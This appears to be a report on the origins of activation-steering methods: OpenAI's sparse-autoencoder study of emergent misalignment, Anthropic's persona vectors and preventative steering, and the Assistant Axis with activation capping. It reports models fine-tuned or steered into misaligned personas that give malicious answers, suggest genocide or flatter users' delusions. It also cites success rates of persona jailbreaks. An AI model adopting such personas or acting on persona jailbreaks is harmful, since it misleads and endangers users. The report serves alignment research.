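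OpenAI's procedure fits its citations. OpenAI added a fixed vector, as Turner's team and the CAA researchers had done, whereas Anthropic's researchers held a feature at a chosen value in *Towards Monosemanticity*. OpenAI added the vector at every token, which is closer to CAA than to activation addition. In a follow-up six months later, two of the OpenAI researchers described the same steering step and cited the CAA paper for it. OpenAI's staff evidently regarded the two outside papers as interchangeable sources for a standard technique.

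The public summary gives less credit for steering. It acknowledges that Betley's team identified the problem and points readers to other groups' work on emergent misalignment, but it explains steering without giving the technique's origin. Anthropic's announcement of Golden Gate Claude also left out where steering came from.

Wang and colleagues say two other projects inspired their comparison of models. In one, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic retrained an SAE along with a model and looked for the features that changed most. In the other, a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks, teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model, and some of them used SAEs. Unlike Bricken's team, OpenAI kept its SAE fixed and measured changes in feature activity.

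Wang and colleagues write that they knew the bad behaviour in advance but still found SAEs useful for narrowing down the mechanisms behind it. They also acknowledge that other groups' comparisons of SAE steering with simpler steering vectors had given mixed results.

All eleven authors list OpenAI as their affiliation, and the version reviewed for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026 has the same eleven authors. In the acknowledgements, they thank Evans, whose organisation discovered the problem, and four people at Anthropic: Bricken, Marks, Jack Lindsey and Evan Hubinger. They also thank Leo Gao of OpenAI for technical advice and infrastructure. Gao had given feedback on the activation-addition forum post in 2023, so at least one person close to the project had known about the outside method for two years.

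### The same idea in three places

Researchers outside OpenAI were studying the same problem in the spring of 2025. In June, a group at Imperial College London reported that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even advice on extreme sports could cause emergent misalignment. Their models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time, compared with 5.9% in the original study. OpenAI's summary recommends the open models that Edward Turner and colleagues made for this work. He is not the Turner who worked on activation addition.

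Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues then studied the internals of one of these models without using an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, they averaged the model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers, and took the difference. Adding the resulting vector to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from a range of misaligned models made them better behaved. This difference in means, the calculation behind CAA, produced much the same main result that OpenAI obtained with 2.1 million features.

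OpenAI did not need an SAE to find a direction that controls misalignment, but the SAE helped show what that direction represents. Soligo's team had one vector for general misalignment and others for particular kinds. OpenAI had ten separate features, along with texts that showed what made each one active, and those texts are the main reason for speaking of a "persona". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), a later paper from the same line of outside work, helps explain why narrow training can cause general misalignment. It isolates one direction for being bad in general and another for being bad only in the field the model is trained on, and finds that the general one fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance. OpenAI's finding that turning up feature #10 improves predictions on bad advice suggests the same.

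Simple subtraction can also reveal what a model was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this by applying simple tools to the differences between a model's activations before and after narrow training. But identifying the subject of the training doesn't explain why a model trained on medical advice would start saying it wants to rule the world, which is what OpenAI was trying to understand.

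The closest parallel to OpenAI's work came from people connected with Anthropic. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen did the work in May 2025 in the Anthropic Fellows programme, mentored by Jack Lindsey, who had led the steering experiments for Golden Gate Claude. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar project and later published what they had in a forum post, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). Both went on to co-write Anthropic's persona-vectors paper. Because Anthropic supervised their project, it does not count as outside work.

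Their method had the same outline as OpenAI's. They trained SAEs on two open chatbots, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned the chatbots on bad medical advice, looked for the features that had shifted, and tested them by steering. To find the shifted features, they subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it, using only the last token before the model's reply, and checked which decoder vectors were closest in direction to the difference. OpenAI had instead averaged each feature's activity over whole prompts.

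Arditi and Chen found features for evil personas, manipulation, sarcasm and, in Llama, nonsense. When they strengthened the nonsense feature and asked how to make a quick buck, Llama's answer was to fold a paper clip 17 times to open a rift to an ice-cream parlour. Removing ten of the features from a single layer reduced misaligned answers considerably but did not eliminate them. The researchers were puzzled that many of the same features also became stronger, though usually less so, in the model they had trained on good medical advice.

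Two labs therefore separately ran nearly the same experiment within weeks of each other, after reading about the same outside discovery. This suggests that the tools were already widely shared. By 2025, a group that had an SAE and had read the 2023 steering papers would naturally try combining the two.

### OpenAI's follow-up work

OpenAI published two further studies in December 2025. Both address weaknesses in the original search.

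The original paper's search covered only features that became more active after bad training. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour, one of the original paper's lead researchers, examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most relative to the original model. Several of them concerned giving advice or answering questions. The one that fell furthest, #-1, was most active on instructional web pages and on the marker that begins each of the assistant's replies, so Dupré la Tour called it the "assistant persona" feature. Turning it back up brought every misaligned model below 1% on both misalignment and incoherence. Turning such features down in a healthy model had only a limited effect. Bad training seems to strengthen the toxic character and weaken the helpful one, and these changes seem to have different effects.

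Ranking features by their change in activity has another weakness, because a feature can become more active without affecting the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked them by their estimated influence on a particular answer. Suppose the model has given a misaligned answer. The loss $L$ measures how unlikely the model considers that answer. The researchers ask how much $L$ would rise if the activation's position along a feature's direction $d_i$ went back to its usual value. Testing this for two million features would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

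$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient, the rate at which $L$ changes as the activation changes. If the activation lies 3 units further along $d_i$ than average, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then $\delta_{i,t}$ is 0.6. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, making the misaligned answer less likely.

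The researchers had a misaligned model answer the same prompts repeatedly until they had 35 pairs, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. For each feature, they subtracted the estimate for the aligned answer from the estimate for the misaligned one, then ranked the features by the average difference. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 in the old one.

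Like CAA, the method contrasts two opposite responses to the same prompt and averages over many pairs. But CAA turns the average difference into a new vector, while OpenAI's researchers used that difference to choose among the SAE's existing directions. They also applied the method to a second fault, a model that agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was most active on angry political writing, and the researchers called it "provocative".

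### Replications on open models

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4o experiments, because the company has not released the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), all four of whom list the University of Bonn as an affiliation, ran the next best test on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. For medicine, law and security, they fine-tuned one version of each model on bad advice and another on good advice, then compared the two. This is better than comparing the retrained model with the original, because it cancels out changes that any training in that field would cause.

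They read descriptions of the 200 features per field that had risen most, chose about 30 for each model, and steered with those. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned. The steering figures are for the best single feature, with incoherence kept within OpenAI's limit of 10%.

| Model | After bad training | After steering a healthy model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 25–35% | 62% |
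| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 21–27% | 16% |

Steering misaligned Google's two Gemma models more than training did, and Qwen less. Gemma 3's best feature, which closely resembled OpenAI's #10, was most active on attempts to switch the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Turning it up made the model introduce itself as a harmful assistant.

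The researchers also ruled out the possibility that pushing any feature hard enough makes a model misbehave. They steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists, and on average 0.2% or less of the answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 2% to 5% for the features chosen by their descriptions. About a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. How much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered, which supports OpenAI's decision to look for a better ranking.

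To find where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the text that most activated them. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mockery. Fine-tuning on these pages did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material produced it in up to 10% of the model's responses. OpenAI had also failed to produce the effect with human-written data. For now, known cases of emergent misalignment depend on machine-written examples or on rewards, so it is unclear how often it would arise by accident from human writing.

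*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger evidence for OpenAI's claim that the characters exist before the bad training. The researchers identified a small set of persona directions in advance and removed them from the model's activations while it trained on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data made it misaligned. But when the researchers edited the directions out of the weights after training, the misalignment came back.

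The Bonn researchers took their model comparison from OpenAI and cite Alexander Turner's team for steering. For two of their four models, they used SAEs that Arditi and Chen had trained. The pair had also already reported three of the four Llama features that caused misalignment.

### Verdict: an outside problem, in-house features and an outside way of steering

OpenAI took up a problem that Betley's team had discovered and named emergent misalignment. The team also supplied the first dataset and the test questions, and OpenAI acknowledges this debt in the first lines of both its paper and its summary.

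OpenAI's method for finding its directions developed in parallel with the outside steering methods of 2023. None of those methods used an SAE, and OpenAI had been training its own SAEs for at least a year before this project. The method did draw on work other than outside steering research. SAEs came out of research at Anthropic and elsewhere, and the idea of searching for features that change during training was partly Anthropic's.

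OpenAI took its method of injecting the directions from outside research. As with Golden Gate Claude, the formula alone would be weak evidence of borrowing, but here the researchers' own citations support it. Anthropic's team had already been changing feature values to test what the features meant, and mentioned the outside methods mainly as background. OpenAI's researchers cite activation addition where they describe the step, say that steering-vector research guided them, and later cite CAA for the same procedure. They also credit Anthropic's 2023 paper for the step, but the version they used, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, comes from the outside work.

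## Anthropic's persona vectors

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen gave up their search for misaligned-persona features in 2025 when they learned of OpenAI's similar project. By August they had published a simpler way to find and control a model's undesirable personas without a sparse autoencoder. They called the directions it finds persona vectors.

Announcing the work on 1 August 2025, Anthropic recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had declared its love for users and threatened them with blackmail, and that xAI's Grok had briefly called itself "MechaHitler". The researchers focused on three traits, "evil", sycophancy and hallucination, and ran smaller experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

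### From a description to a vector

The pipeline needs only a trait's name and a short description, and the rest is automatic. For "evil", the description refers to clear, harmful intent towards others. The steps below follow *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the notes in *Literature Review* by jeybird248, a reader of the paper.

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions that could bring out the trait, such as one about how to treat animals. Some of the questions go towards making the vector and the rest towards testing it.
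2. The model under study answers each question ten times under each system prompt.
3. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The pipeline keeps answers that score above 50 under a prompt that encourages the trait, and answers that score below 50 under an opposing prompt.
4. The pipeline averages the residual stream over all the tokens of each remaining answer. It then subtracts the average for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

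In symbols, the persona vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|A_+|}\sum_{a\in A_+}\bar h^\ell(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A_-|}\sum_{a\in A_-}\bar h^\ell(a)$$

$A_+$ and $A_-$ are the sets of answers with and without the trait, and $\bar h^\ell(a)$ is the residual stream averaged over the tokens of answer $a$. The team computed a vector at each candidate layer and used steering tests to choose among them.

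In tests, steering a model with the vectors also changed its behaviour. In examples reproduced in The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*, a model steered with the evil vector suggested genocide, and one steered with the hallucination vector invented a recipe for Martian soup.

The vectors can also be used to read a model's activations. The team wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations at the last token of the prompt lay along the persona vector. The further they lay along it, the more of the trait appeared in the answer. A developer could therefore predict a bad answer before the model starts writing it. The researchers fairly present this as confirming earlier work, since Andy Zou's team had read concepts from activations in much the same way in 2023.

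### The same arithmetic as contrastive activation addition

CAA's central calculation also subtracts one average from another. CAA averages the differences between paired answers, whereas the persona pipeline takes the difference between two averages, but the results are the same when every answer is paired. The methods differ in where the contrasting examples come from and where the researchers record the activations, and on both points persona vectors are closer to how Zou's team studied lying than to CAA.

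| | CAA | Representation engineering (lying) | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the contrast | Answer letter A or B | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | Opposing system prompts |
| Author of the examples | Mostly an existing Anthropic dataset | The researchers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Activations recorded | At the answer letter | At every token of the answer | At every token of the answer, then averaged |
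| Calculation | Difference in means | Usually principal component analysis | Difference in means |

Automation is the pipeline's clearest improvement. CAA needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, and nobody had a ready-made set for apathy. With the new pipeline, a researcher can get a vector for apathy by writing a sentence about it.

Using free-form answers is also an improvement in principle, because the persona pipeline takes its vector directly from how the model talks. CAA takes its vector from a single letter and assumes that letter represents a whole way of talking.

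The filtering in step 3 may mix topic into the persona vector. CAA's matched pairs cancel out the topic exactly, but in the persona pipeline the judge may reject more answers on one side than on the other. If a model readily gave evil answers about animals but rarely about taxes, the "evil" average would contain more about animals than the other average, and some of that difference would end up in the vector. Tom White's smile vector picked up gender in the same way. Forty varied questions reduce the problem but do not rule it out.

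It is also not obvious why the vector works so well. The team computes it from answers that already show the trait, yet it predicts and controls answers the model has not yet given. The researchers suspect that personas persist over many tokens, so a model that has just expressed one will probably keep expressing it, but they call the mechanism unclear.

*VSPO* (2026), a paper on steering during reinforcement learning, describes activation addition and CAA as the early steering methods and persona vectors as a version of them specialised for character traits.

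### Adding the trait during training

Most of the project's new work concerned fine-tuning. Inspired by emergent misalignment, the team made training datasets that give a model bad traits. One contains school maths problems with mistakes in the answers. A model trained on it became more evil and sycophantic, and hallucinated more.

The researchers first subtracted the persona vector from the trained model's activations while it generated text. This reversed the change in personality but also lowered the model's score on MMLU. They then tried adding the evil vector to the model's activations during training and removing it afterward. The resulting model was much less evil than one trained on the same data without the vector. Anthropic calls this method preventative steering and compares it loosely to a vaccine.

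A simplified calculation shows why it works. Suppose the training answers would be easiest to predict if the model's activations lay $m$ units further along the evil vector than they do now. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights until they supply the whole shift. If the researchers supply $\alpha$ units themselves, the weights have to learn only the remainder:

$$s = m - \alpha$$

Suppose $m = 4$. Without steering, the weights learn a shift of 4, and the model keeps it after training. With $\alpha = 3$, they learn a shift of 1. With $\alpha = 4$, they learn no shift, so once the researchers remove the vector, the model is no more evil than it was before training. With $\alpha = 5$, the weights learn a shift of −1 to compensate, and the model ends up less evil than it was before training.

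Real networks will not follow this sum exactly, but the last case does seem to occur. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 on medical answers that do not encourage any of the traits. Preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their ordinary levels, to about zero.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general explanation. They consider training in which a model $\pi_0$ receives a reward $r$ for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying too far from where it started. The best possible result of such training is

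$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training makes each response more or less likely according to its reward. Suppose part of the reward comes from a quality nobody meant to reward, such as flattery. If steering has already made flattering responses more likely by the right amount, that part of the reward gives the model no reason to learn flattery. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept. They tested it on Llama 3.1 by rewriting 5% of the training examples to show traits such as overconfidence. Steering towards the trait during training substantially reduced how much of it the model learned.

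### The method that preventative steering builds on

The idea of changing activations during fine-tuning came from outside Anthropic. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in July 2025. In the passage introducing preventative steering, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, the persona vectors paper credits Casademunt et al. (2025) with showing that such interventions can control what a model learns. The Anthropic researchers describe their method as building on this paradigm, so this report classes the reference as a methods citation.

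CAFT removes an unwanted concept from the activations throughout training. If $\hat v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest version of CAFT and preventative steering can be written side by side:

$$\text{CAFT: } h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{preventative steering: } h' = h + \alpha\,\hat v$$

CAFT sets the activation's position along the direction to zero, while preventative steering moves it by a fixed amount towards the trait. When the persona-vector team ran CAFT with its own vectors, the method worked for evil and sycophancy but was far less effective for hallucination. The team's hypothesis is that CAFT works here because it also moves activations towards the trait, as preventative steering does. An ordinary chatbot's activations lie well to the negative side of the evil and sycophancy vectors, but close to zero on the hallucination vector.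 If the model sits at −4 on evil, setting it to zero is the same as adding 4 units of evil. If it sits at −0.2 on hallucination, setting it to zero adds almost nothing.

An outside comparison also gives some support to preventative steering. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) at the Center on Long-Term Risk trained models on data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as writing in French while giving dangerous advice. They measured how much of each trait survived in nine set-ups. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off than CAFT and was roughly level with inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards. The team's own method, which replaces the vector with a small trained add-on to the model's weights, did better than all three. The team reports wide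 margins of error and large differences between set-ups.

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that makes the model show the trait, and in three of the set-ups no such prompt worked. Preventative steering, which uses a fixed vector instead of an instruction, still succeeded in two of them.

### What it cost

Anthropic's announcement reports that the method causes little to no loss of general ability. The first reader to question this asked whether the team had tried it on harmless data, where it might do damage for no benefit. The researchers replied with a preliminary result from training Qwen 2.5 on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector at a strength of 3, which is enough to remove all the evil that the worst medical dataset would otherwise cause.

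| Qwen 2.5 | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuned on correct medical answers | 68.8 |
| The same, with preventative steering | 72.3 |

The steered model also learned the medical material, and its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4%, the same as the unsteered model's. Strangely, steering toward evil protected the model's general knowledge, and the researchers did not explain why. The result comes from one dataset and one vector.

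Follow-up experiments by Chen and Arditi found that steering can also reduce how much a model learns from new training data, which MMLU does not measure. They used Claude to write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, turned each into 20 short conversations, and trained Qwen 2.5 on the result. New true facts look much like invented ones to a model, so this training could teach it to make things up, and it did hallucinate more afterward. Both kinds of steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but they also lowered accuracy on the new facts. Accuracy was about 6% before training and 93% after it, compared with 79% with preventative steering and 37% with ordinary steering after training. Preventative steering is clearly better, but losing 14 points still matters if the purpose was to teach the facts.

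Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for damage to the models' safety. They applied Anthropic's unmodified extraction pipeline to three open models. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, which agrees with the original finding. They then measured how often each model complied with the harmful requests in the HarmBench test. The table shows the compliance rates without steering and at strength 3, the highest they tried.

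| Model | Trained on sycophantic data, sycophancy vector | Trained on hallucinated data, hallucination vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 8.2% → 11.9% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 20% → 14% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 48% → 48% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector made every model much safer. Much of this gain probably came from restoring refusals that the hallucinated data seems to have broken down. The sycophancy vector had small effects in no consistent direction, but on another safety test it raised the larger Qwen model's compliance from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores did not reveal these changes.

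Tang's team also got much weaker suppression of the traits. At the highest strength, the models still scored 70% or more for hallucination, against nearly 100% without steering. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because Tang's team steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi's follow-up steered at all of them, and Riché's team used a strength of 5. Each of Tang's figures also comes from a single run. But the published method may not work at the first attempt on a new model.

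### Flagging training data

A persona vector can also be used before training starts, to estimate what a dataset will do to a model. For each example, the researchers compare the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given by itself. They record the average activations for both and measure how much further the dataset's answer lies along the persona vector. Averaged over a dataset of $N$ examples, this "projection difference" is

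$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\bar h(x_i,y_i) - \bar h(x_i,y'_i)\big]\cdot\hat v$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the dataset's answer, $y'_i$ the model's own answer and $\hat v$ the persona vector scaled to length 1.

The comparison with the model's own answer matters because some prompts invite flattery from anyone. Suppose a training answer scores 10 on the sycophancy vector, but the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 11. Training on this example will make the model slightly less sycophantic. A training answer that scores only 7 is more worrying if the model's own answer scores 3.

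On the team's own datasets, the projection difference predicted well how strongly each trait appeared after training. Because those datasets had been built to produce the traits, the researchers also ran a harder test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They trained separate models on the examples with the highest projection difference for a trait, the examples with the lowest, and a random selection. Models trained on the high group showed more of the trait than those trained on the random selection, and models trained on the low group usually showed less.

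The same pattern held after a language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait, so the method finds examples that a language model misses when reading the text. For example, requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions scored high for hallucination, though most readers would not see either as dangerous training data.

The 2023 papers on activation addition, CAA and representation engineering did not use their vectors to screen training data, and Anthropic's researchers list this among their new applications. The method requires the model to write its own answer to every example, which takes a lot of compute for a very large dataset.

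### Who did the work

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey wrote the paper. The DeepLearning.AI article lists their affiliations as Anthropic, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI safety organisations Constellation and Truthful AI. According to Anthropic, participants in its Fellows programme led the research.

Before the persona vectors project, Evans had worked on emergent misalignment and Lindsey on Golden Gate Claude. Arditi had led a 2024 study, outside Anthropic, that used difference in means to find a single direction controlling whether a chatbot refuses a request. Nina Panickssery, who devised CAA, co-wrote that study.

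Arditi's history matters most for the question of debt, because Arditi had already used the difference in means to control refusal, working with the person who had used it to control sycophancy, and did not need to reinvent it at Anthropic. But there is no public account of whether Lindsey or the Fellows proposed the project. Samuel Marks of Anthropic also co-wrote the CAFT paper, so the work that preventative steering builds on came from a team of Anthropic and outside researchers too.

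The team worked on two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, probably because of the programme's rules. Under the 2026 terms, as given in UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, Fellows mainly use outside infrastructure such as open models. Unlike Golden Gate Claude, persona vectors required no privileged access to a commercial model, so a university group with the same idea could have run the experiments, and Tang's team could check them.

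Chen later joined Anthropic and by April 2026 was listed under the company's name as a core contributor to Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

### Credit in the announcement and in the press

Anthropic's announcement credits "prior research in the field", and the researchers' own account uses the same phrase. This assessment is based on these statements, the passage about CAFT and the method itself. It does not cover the paper's reference list, so it remains unclear whether the paper cites CAA or representation engineering for its methods.

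The acknowledgement is vague, but it comes at the right point, in the sentence that introduces the extraction step, and it gives more credit than the Golden Gate Claude announcement did. However, when Anthropic reports in the post that steering a finished model makes it less capable, it says that this echoes "our previous results on steering", as though steering research had begun at Anthropic. The researchers' version of the sentence leaves out "our".

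Little of this reached the press. The Decoder opened its report by saying that Anthropic "has developed a technique" for monitoring, controlling and preventing personality traits, and the only earlier work it mentioned was Anthropic's own Golden Gate Bridge feature. VentureBeat credited the Fellows programme and explained that the research builds on the idea of traits as linear directions, but didn't say whose idea that was. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* also named the programme.

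The Decoder's sentence is right about prevention but misleading about the rest, since outside researchers had published ways of monitoring and controlling traits two years earlier. On the day of the announcement, Kellogg summarised the extraction method, remarked that it felt a lot like Golden Gate Claude, and wondered what was new. The extraction step is closer to CAA than to Golden Gate Claude, so the comparison shows how thoroughly Anthropic's chatbot had come to stand for steering in general.

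### Verdict: adapted

Anthropic adapted persona vectors from outside work. Its team found the direction by combining the arithmetic of CAA with the opposing instructions of representation engineering, and added automation, a filter and a longer stretch of text to average over. The shared arithmetic alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because several groups reached it separately. The main evidence is the paper's acknowledgement of earlier research, together with Arditi's own history with the method. Anthropic's earlier steering research doesn't offer an alternative origin, since Lindsey's team used difference in means in 2024 only as a comparison for its SAE features.

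The persona-vector team also adapted preventative steering from CAFT, but the change is large enough to be a contribution of its own. Casademunt's team removed a concept during training, while the persona-vector team added it, explained why that should work better, and showed a case in which it did. The persona-vector team appears to have come up with screening data by projection difference on its own. Anthropic can therefore fairly claim new uses for a vector that outside researchers had already shown how to make.

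## The Assistant Axis and emotion vectors

In 2026 Anthropic published two more studies built on steering. They help check the earlier verdicts because the outside methods were by then nearly three years old and available to anyone in the field. The first, from January, maps the characters that open models can play and tests a way to keep a chatbot from drifting away from its usual one. The second, from April, looks for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model whose activations outside researchers cannot see.

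### 275 characters and one main direction

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wanted to locate the helpful assistant, the character developers train a model to play, among all the other characters it could play. They used the open models Gemma 2 from Google (27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 from Alibaba (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 from Meta (70 billion).

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the team drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. The team then averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the answers in each group and called the result a role vector. Some roles yielded one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play,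 so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors. The procedure closely follows the one for persona vectors, with characters in place of traits.

The team then applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, lay 0.03 from the consultant end on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1.

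Lu and colleagues took this direction to measure how much a model resembles its default assistant. They then computed it more simply:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} v_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation over the model's ordinary answers, $R$ is the set of roles the model played fully, and $v_r$ is the vector for role $r$. The result, the Assistant Axis, is a difference in means between the assistant and the average of every other character. The team recommends this subtraction over the principal component because in another model that component might represent something else.

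The axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The first principal component was nearly the same when the researchers ran the same texts through the version of Gemma 2 without chatbot training. Steering such base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves as therapists or consultants and mention religious purposes less often. This supports OpenAI's view that models learn characters from ordinary text and that later training selects among them.

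### Drifting away from the assistant

Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to fully adopt a role. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced a mystical, theatrical style, and Qwen in the role of a debugger said it prayed to "the god of the code".

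Steering in the other direction, towards the assistant, significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to a harmless answer rather than refusing. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, while the same questions without a jailbreak got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

Models can also move away from the assistant end without a jailbreak. The team had other AI models play users in long conversations. Requests for help with coding and writing kept all three models near the assistant end, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them far away from it. In one conversation about whether Qwen was conscious, the simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

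"Drift" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the models seem to respond to each user message more than they keep moving in one direction on their own. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer.

Position on the axis also predicts harm only moderately well. The team gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second, and the correlation between the first turn's position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Moving away from the assistant lets the model take on other characters, and some of them are harmless. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied more often.

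### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant risks making a model less capable, so the team developed a gentler intervention called activation capping. It changes an activation only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0\big)$$

If $v$ has length 1, then $h\cdot v$ is the activation's position on the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$. The table compares this with adding a fixed amount of 4 and with clamping, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, for four tokens and a threshold of 10.

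| Position before steering | After adding 4 | After clamping to 10 | After capping at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| −2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Capping leaves the first two tokens unchanged, while the other methods change at least one of them. The team set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in its role-play data, about where the average assistant answer lies. Capping a single layer had little effect, so the team capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama.

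On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, the best setting reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's announcement gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same jailbreaks and tests they reported, so the true reduction is probably a little smaller than either figure. They also replayed the worrying conversations with capping on. Qwen stopped encouraging the user's delusions. Llama, which had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, now recognised the distress and suggested talking to other people.

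Lu and colleagues point out that they tested no frontier model and no model trained to reason step by step. Another limit is language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports using the persona-vector method to compute a separate assistant vector in each of many languages and comparing each with the English one. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text but only 0.71 for those with little. The vectors for the second group were also about half as long, so the assistant and the other characters lie closer together in those languages. A cap calibrated on English may therefore work less well for people who write in languages with little training text, and safety training may also be weakest for them.

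### Verdict on the Assistant Axis: adapted

Christina Lu, the first author, lists affiliations with MATS, the Anthropic Fellows programme and the University of Oxford. Jonathan Michala lists MATS, and Jack Gallagher, Kyle Fish and Jack Lindsey list Anthropic. Lindsey had also supervised the persona vectors work. The team thanks Cem Anil, a co-author of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, for early mentorship. The paper does not record who proposed the project.

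Lu and colleagues draw most directly on work by other Anthropic Fellows. They cite the persona-vectors paper when explaining how they compute their vectors, and describe their methods as similar. The persona-vectors method was adapted from the outside work of 2023, so this step draws on outside research indirectly.

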